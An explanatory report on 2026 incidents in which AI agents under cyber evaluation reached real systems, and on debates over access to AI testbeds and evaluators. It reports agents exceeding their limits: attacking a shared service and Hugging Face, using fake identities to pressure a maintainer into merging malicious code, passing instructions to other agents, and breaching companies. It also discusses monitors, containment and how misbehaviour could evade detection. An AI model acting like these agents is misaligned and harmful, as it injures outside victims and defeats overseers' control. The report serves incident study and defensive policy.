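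OpenAI limited the investigation to July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms as extremely restrictive and called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States.

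The number of agents and their ability to communicate made the barriers much weaker. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of finding a way through a barrier, and that all attempts are independent. By the same formula as for repeated attacks on a cyber range, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-0.001)^{1200}$, or about 70%. If there is a second, equally strong barrier and the agents cannot communicate, one agent has to get through both, and the chance that any of them does so is only about 0.12%. But if the first agent through tells the others how, all 1,200 can attack the second barrier, and the chance that both barriers fail rises to about $0.70^2$, or 49%. Blocking messages between agents can therefore matter as much as adding another barrier.

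### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the shared service from its research environment. It required every research workload there to use a small virtual machine and at first denied all of them outbound network access. By July 25, it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

Its longer-term plan includes regular automated attacks on its own defences, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better containment alone would not remove a model's tendency to cheat when it can.

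OpenAI also says the monitoring in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. Testers have good reason to turn off a filter that blocks attacks, because the filter would lower the model's score. A monitor that only alerts staff would not affect the score, so testers have much less reason to leave it out.

### AISI's tests with internet access

AISI's incident happened between July 25 and 28, 2026, in an exercise comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access and with the developers' filters against cyberattacks turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

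In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident, but it admits that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-task actions, across 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them. A few early actions may therefore have led to others, which makes these rates a poor basis for ranking the two models.

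On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, not from anyone watching the test, and the behaviour had started up to three days earlier.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and because a capable human attacker would have it too. It had judged the risk of this access acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It did not tell the agents to avoid misusing the internet or deceiving people, because it was not clear that such instructions were necessary.

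AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. It also plans to check that each task can be solved within the rules, and it is searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind.

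### Anthropic, Google and Meta

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) and added that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

TechRadar attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but their machines were online. An agent that accepted these instructions had no reason to think a company it found was real. This makes the breaches weaker evidence of bad intent than an attack by an agent that knew it was online, but it did not make the companies any safer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said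 it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) also lists Google and Meta among the companies whose models left test environments and hacked real organisations. Google's and Meta's incidents occurred during tests at the contractor Irregular. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and NPR reported in August that Meta's AI had breached an outside firm because of a sandbox error. According to TechRadar, Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by Gemini. When an outside contractor runs the test, the developer and contractor need to agree who checks the network settings and who watches the agents.

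### Three causes and their remedies

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all needed better network isolation, but for different reasons.

| Cause | Example | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier failed | OpenAI | Several independent barriers, with regular attempts to break them |
| A configuration mistake | Anthropic | A check from inside the sandbox before each run that the internet is out of reach |
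| A deliberate choice | AISI | A decision for each test on whether agents need the internet, and which sites |

One remedy cannot replace another. At OpenAI, a check at the start of a run could have shown that the internet was unreachable and still missed the flaw that agents found later.

Badly set tasks contributed in two of the cases. OpenAI's agent first attacked the shared service when it could not open the files for its spreadsheet. In several of AISI's runs, mistaken instructions made it appear that the agent had to break the rules to succeed. Some of AISI's agents went too far even with the correct instructions, so badly set tasks are only part of the explanation. But a tester can easily remove this source of pressure by first having someone complete the task within the rules.

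### Realism against containment

AISI could have prevented its incident by cutting off the agent's internet access, but this would have made the test less realistic. Real attackers look up documentation, download tools and search for leaked passwords. An agent without these resources may fail a task that it could complete outside the test, so the tester would underestimate the danger.

Testers have options between an open connection and none. They can allow only the sites that the task needs, or copy the necessary software onto an internal server. OpenAI had done the latter, and its agents attacked the server. Such a server needs as much protection as the sandbox itself.

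Another option is to simulate the internet, as AISI did in its September test of out-of-scope attacks by GPT-6 Astra. No outsider can then get hurt, but the agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial. Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the agent thinks it is in a simulation, $r_s$ its rate of unsanctioned attacks in those runs and $r_w$ its rate when it thinks the targets are real. The tester observes only the overall rate:

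$$r = a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_w$$

Suppose the agent thinks it is in a simulation in 80% of runs, and the observed attack rate is 10%. It might attack in 12% of the runs it thinks are simulated and 2% of the others, or in 8% and 18%. Both pairs give the same overall rate, but in the second case the agent is nine times as likely to attack when it thinks the targets are real. In practice, the tester does not know $a$ either. Agents' written reasoning gives some clues, but AISI's analysis of the July incident still presents a "mixed picture" of what its agents understood.

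A real connection does not solve this problem, since an agent can mistake the real internet for part of the test. It seems sensible to start new models in a simulation and open connections one at a time, only when a test requires them.

### CAISI's ten practices

On October 16, 2026, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices for developers and testers of highly capable agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits, and a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

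Under this definition, AISI's case counts even though nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because the limits can be implicit. The takeover of OpenAI's shared service in June also counts, because an incident does not have to affect an outsider.

The practices cover five stages. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises them all:

- To prepare, operators should give agents only the access they need, limit communication between them and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should state the limits of the task clearly and expect agents to find any mistake in the setup. Leaders should review the risks before a run starts.
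- To detect incidents, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or logs. Operators should also set "canaries", or traps that reveal when an agent has crossed a boundary.
- To respond, operators should shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence. People should verify the main facts, and so should models from a different family.
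- To recover, operators should rebuild the environment from trusted copies and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- To report, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal duties and voluntarily share details with CAISI and the NSA.

OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. Pausing similar agents then might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. When recovering from an incident that happened during training, developers should avoid responses that make future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising a model only when a monitor catches it might teach the model to evade the monitor.

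The agencies also warn against relying on AI alone to monitor agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers do so almost entirely because there is too much data for people to read, according to Johnson. In the Hugging Face case, one person spending 30 seconds on each message would need about 15 working weeks to read 70,000 messages. People can realistically check only alerts and samples.

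### Criticism and later work

A TechRadar article objects that the practices are for organisations that train or test agents, not for the agents' victims. It also notes that the recommended monitoring leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which agents act on other systems. This criticism is useful because an agent would find it harder to falsify an outside company's login records than the records in the agent's testbed. The article also objects that the definition excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, but this gap matters less because existing guidance on cybersecurity incidents already covers such attacks.

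Victims may also learn of a breach late. TechRadar reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach involving the government's Medicare portal. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The agencies recommend notifying affected parties, but operators must first detect the incident.

The practices are voluntary, though National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and having independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

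On November 2, NIST published a report on a workshop about AI incidents that it had held in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST plans to revise its main guide to cybersecurity incidents and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST also plans a working group on monitoring and containing agents. Participants warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can respond, so future guidance will have to specify which shutdowns should happen without waiting for human approval.

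## The case for closing a testbed and the case against

Suppose a government announces that a new AI model gives no useful help to anyone trying to make a chemical weapon, and a university team wants to check. The team needs to know what the testers asked, how they marked the answers and how much help they would have counted as useful. It also needs a version of the model with reduced safeguards, since the public one may refuse to answer. The government and the developer have good reasons to withhold some of this, but each reason applies to only part of what the team needs.

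### Six reasons to restrict access

The marking scheme for a test of chemical or nuclear knowledge may be more dangerous than the questions. This is a good reason to keep a test secret if a capable reader would learn something from it that they could not easily find elsewhere. It does not apply to questions from an ordinary textbook, even if they are about poisons.

Published results can also show attackers what works. In 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two new security flaws and combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. Publishing the attack immediately would have put users at risk. Once a developer has fixed a flaw, there is much less reason to hide it, and OpenAI described this attack in outline that September. Flaws in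 open-weight models are harder to handle because nobody can repair the copies already downloaded.

Someone could steal or misuse a model with reduced safeguards. How dangerous this is depends on what criminals can already get. If a free open-weight model gives the same help, a theft would hurt the developer's business but add little risk for the public.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of testers. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that unreleased weights are valuable targets for foreign spies, and that attackers look for the partner with the weakest security. It discusses scientific partnerships, but the argument also applies to testing. Sending a model's weights to ten universities is riskier than sending them to one, even if all ten teams are honest.

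Developers also want to protect commercial secrets. Withholding a detail is reasonable when it would help a competitor and readers can judge the risk without it. But the details that would help a competitor are often ones readers need to judge the risk, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. For example, a company's training method may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why its model deceives testers.

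Publishing a test can spoil it through contamination, but only if the testers want to reuse the questions. An agent may also harm outsiders if it can reach their systems, as happened several times in 2026. Secrecy does not prevent this harm and may delay a warning to the victims.

The table matches each reason with the restriction it supports.

| Reason | What to restrict | What the operator can still publish |
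|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | Questions, marking scheme and detailed answers | Method, number of questions and total score |
| Results that help attackers | Details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it | How serious the flaw is, with the details later |
| Theft or misuse of the model | Who can query it, copy it or read its answers | Method and scores |
| Commercial secrets | Specific technical details | Findings, and how the redactions affect them |
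| Contamination | Questions still in use | Scores, samples and retired questions |
| Harm to outsiders | The agent's access to other systems | The whole test, if nothing else in it is sensitive |

METR restricts access to unreleased models but makes the agent software it uses for its tests public. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers on an evaluation can query an unreleased model or read its answers. Colleagues refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda".

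The security agencies do not appear to have published a detailed defence of their secrecy, so it is hard to tell which of these reasons the NSA relies on. Concerns about hazardous knowledge and contamination could each justify hiding its benchmark questions, but neither would explain why the number of models it has tested is secret.

### The case for openness

The best argument for openness is that testers make mistakes, and most of the people who could find those mistakes can't see a secret test. Because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, OpenAI could show that many of them were faulty. Anyone who reads NIST's published plan for AITE can notice that the penalties in its video test seem to be reversed.

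The science of testing is also immature, so readers cannot assume that an agency followed a reliable standard procedure. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results meaningful outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, says testing agents introduces many more sources of variation than testing a model alone.

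A public testbed lets outsiders check governments' evaluations as well as developers'. A developer wants a reassuring result because it has a product to sell. A government may want one too, for instance because its own agencies already use the model or because it wants its country's companies to succeed. If outsiders can run the same test on several models, they can check whether officials judged domestic and foreign ones by the same standard.

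How much a reassuring statement is worth depends on how often the testers would give one by mistake. Let $h$ be the probability, before the test, that the model gives useful help with a weapon. Let $m$ be the chance that the testers would announce "no useful help" even if it did, because they missed the danger or someone suppressed it. If they always clear a harmless model, the probability that the model is dangerous despite the announcement is

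$$\frac{h\,m}{h\,m+(1-h)}$$

With $h = 20\%$, the announcement lowers the probability to about 2% if $m$ is 10%, but only to 13% if $m$ is 60%. The public can estimate $m$ only by learning how the testers worked.

This argument is weaker for tests with hazardous content. Few people can judge whether an answer about a nerve agent is correct, so publishing the test would add few competent reviewers. Another ten qualified chemists with access to the restricted test might find most of the errors that publication would reveal, at much less risk. For these tests, the argument supports admitting more reviewers, including some whom the government did not pick.

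The university team can do some work without secret information. It could ask beginners to plan the production of a harmless chemical that is about equally difficult to make, and give half of them the public version of the model. If the model helped that half a great deal, the government's claim would look doubtful but would not be disproved, because a weapon may require facts that the model lacks or refuses to give.

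In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed a letter warning that AI companies' terms of use discouraged independent safety tests. ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks* reports that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. The signatories asked for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing.

### Who cannot take part

Registration keeps out few researchers except those who need to stay anonymous. Fees are a bigger obstacle. A European company may get a large discount on a robot trial, but a small research group with no grant may be unable to pay for a test.

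Nationality rules can delay part of a team. If the university's best chemist were not a US citizen, Argonne's authorisation process could delay their work by months. A team based outside the United States could not use the NAIRR pilot at all.

Requiring security clearances excludes the most people. A researcher must also have a "need to know", which officials usually recognise in people who work for them, so someone who wants to find out whether the officials are wrong will struggle to qualify. If one member of the university team did get access, they could tell the others only what the government agreed to release.

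Even the outside testers a developer admits may see too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that such testers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what this means.

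### Publishing the method and scores

A tester can publish the method and scores while keeping the questions private, as Scale AI did with DualChem. Anthropic's trial on biological weapons shows how much a tester can disclose without helping anyone build a weapon. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

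Suppose the government in the example published a similar description. It gave ten beginners the model and ten others only a search engine, and two in each group produced a workable plan. It concluded that the model gives no useful help. The university team could calculate the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between the groups:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16+0.16}{10}} \approx 0.35$$

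Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates and $n$ is the number of people in each group. The formula is rough for such small groups, but a margin of 35 percentage points means the model might more than double a beginner's chance of success. The government would need about 135 people per group to detect an increase from 20% to 35% four times out of five. Grading plans gives more information than marking them pass or fail, so a trial like Anthropic's could use fewer people.

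The team could therefore show, without seeing any of the questions, that the claim was too strong. But it could not check whether the markers knew their subject, whether the beginners used the model well or whether the developer had removed the safeguards.

The meaning of "no useful help" also needs to be clear, because a model might add nothing for a trained chemist but save a beginner weeks, or the other way round. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports specify which claim the setup was designed to test.

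### Cleared reviewers from outside the agency

The government could also admit outside reviewers to the secret material. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for the classified hacking benchmark that President Trump ordered in June. Its main criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch errors.

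The Federation wants the Department of Defense to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government under contract. They have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money but considers this manageable.

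The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to frontier models. A power company could then tell whether it qualified, which it cannot do now. The Federation does not ask the government to publish the benchmark itself.

This modest proposal would reveal no secrets and would probably catch some errors. But the centers, though independent of the developers, are not independent of the government. A center that found a serious fault in the benchmark would have to report it to the department that pays for most of its work.

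The idea could help the university team only if the government extended it from hacking to chemistry. The team would then have a second opinion from people who had seen the questions and answers. The team could not check that opinion, but it could learn more if the center published how many errors it had found and whether it agreed with the final decision.

### Tests on a model that the tester cannot copy

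Outside testers usually send questions to a model on the developer's servers. This protects the weights, but the developer may see the questions. If the developer sends the weights to the tester instead, the questions stay private but the tester could copy the model. Confidential computing is meant to protect both the weights and the questions.

In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for secure AI evaluations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) gives intellectual property, data protection and national security as reasons models or test data may have to stay confidential. CAISI does not appear to have published any results from this work yet.

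OpenMined's software is called PySyft. A confidential test with such a system works roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will load the model, give it the questions and produce the results.
2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the tester encrypts the questions. Each keeps its own key.
3. A server starts the program in an enclave, a protected area whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even the server's administrator cannot read it.
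4. The hardware issues a signed fingerprint of the program, a step known as attestation. Both sides compare this with the fingerprint of the program they agreed on. If someone has added a line that saves a copy of the questions, the fingerprints will differ and neither side will release its key.
5. If the fingerprints match, both keys go to the enclave, which decrypts the weights and questions inside the protected memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same order of steps for the weights in a commercial system.
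6. The model answers the questions, and the program releases only the results that both sides approved.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes double-blind tests of one of Google's smaller Gemini models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran one test with unreleased questions from MLCommons, a group that makes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers.

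This was a clear advance on a 2024 trial by UK AISI and Anthropic, which used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. But the accounts come from organisations that took part. The enclaves also ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust that the hardware and the cloud service worked as promised. The program's fingerprint does not prove that the developer supplied the right model, so a developer could submit a weaker version unless the testers had some way to identify the weights.

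The arrangement would appeal to the university team mainly because the team could bring its own questions without needing to see the government's test or take possession of a dangerous model. If the questions had short, fixed answers, a program in the enclave could mark the model's replies and release only the total score, so nobody would read a hazardous reply.

Longer answers are harder to grade, because a chemist would have to read them to judge whether a plan would work. Measuring how much the model helps people also requires people to use it, and beginners in a two-day trial would see its answers unencrypted on their screens. Confidential computing is therefore better suited to testing what a model knows than to measuring uplift. The developer would also have to agree to provide a version without safeguards.

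### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. They can examine the training data, internal models and staff discussions that an outside tester never sees. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic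 removed.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR does but can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

SecureBio, the non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Until then, Anthropic can block publication on the subject the university team wants to check.

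*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary on one of Anthropic's models, calls for a stronger review. It criticises the lack of any disclosed independent assessment of the non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks. It recommends, at minimum, an outside assessor who can see all the data behind the company's conclusion, ask follow-up questions and publish a verdict. A member of the university team could do this job without the team receiving the data. The others would have to rely on that colleague's judgement, but they would at least have chosen the assessor.

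OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the firms will get some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and saved versions of models. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

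The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four partners credible but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

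OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. Apollo has some protection, because OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

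Such statements make redactions much less harmful. METR used one in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies made no redactions important to METR's conclusions beyond those noted. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know what kind of information is missing.

The evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators. METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff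 in private.

### Choosing one's own examiner

In all these voluntary schemes, the developer chooses its own examiner. Suppose it can choose from five, who would miss a real danger 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. If the public believes there is a 20% chance of danger, a clean report from an examiner chosen at random should lower that estimate to about 8%. If the developer knowingly picks the most lenient examiner, a clean report should lower it only to 15%.

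A developer that wants people to believe its results has a reason to choose a respected examiner, and Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR. But the developer can still limit what a strict examiner may investigate or publish. Reuters' sources said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5, although their leaders had publicly promised editorial independence in September.

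The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, although it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted confidential information redacted but did not want approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Financial ties create another conflict of interest. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. The two companies also have a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

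On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said in a public letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies. Accenture would not meet this condition. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

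Anthropic says it funds Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. If a pooled fund also assigned the examiners, developers could no longer pick the most lenient one. The fund could assign a university team to check a claim about chemical weapons even if neither the developer nor the government would have chosen that team.
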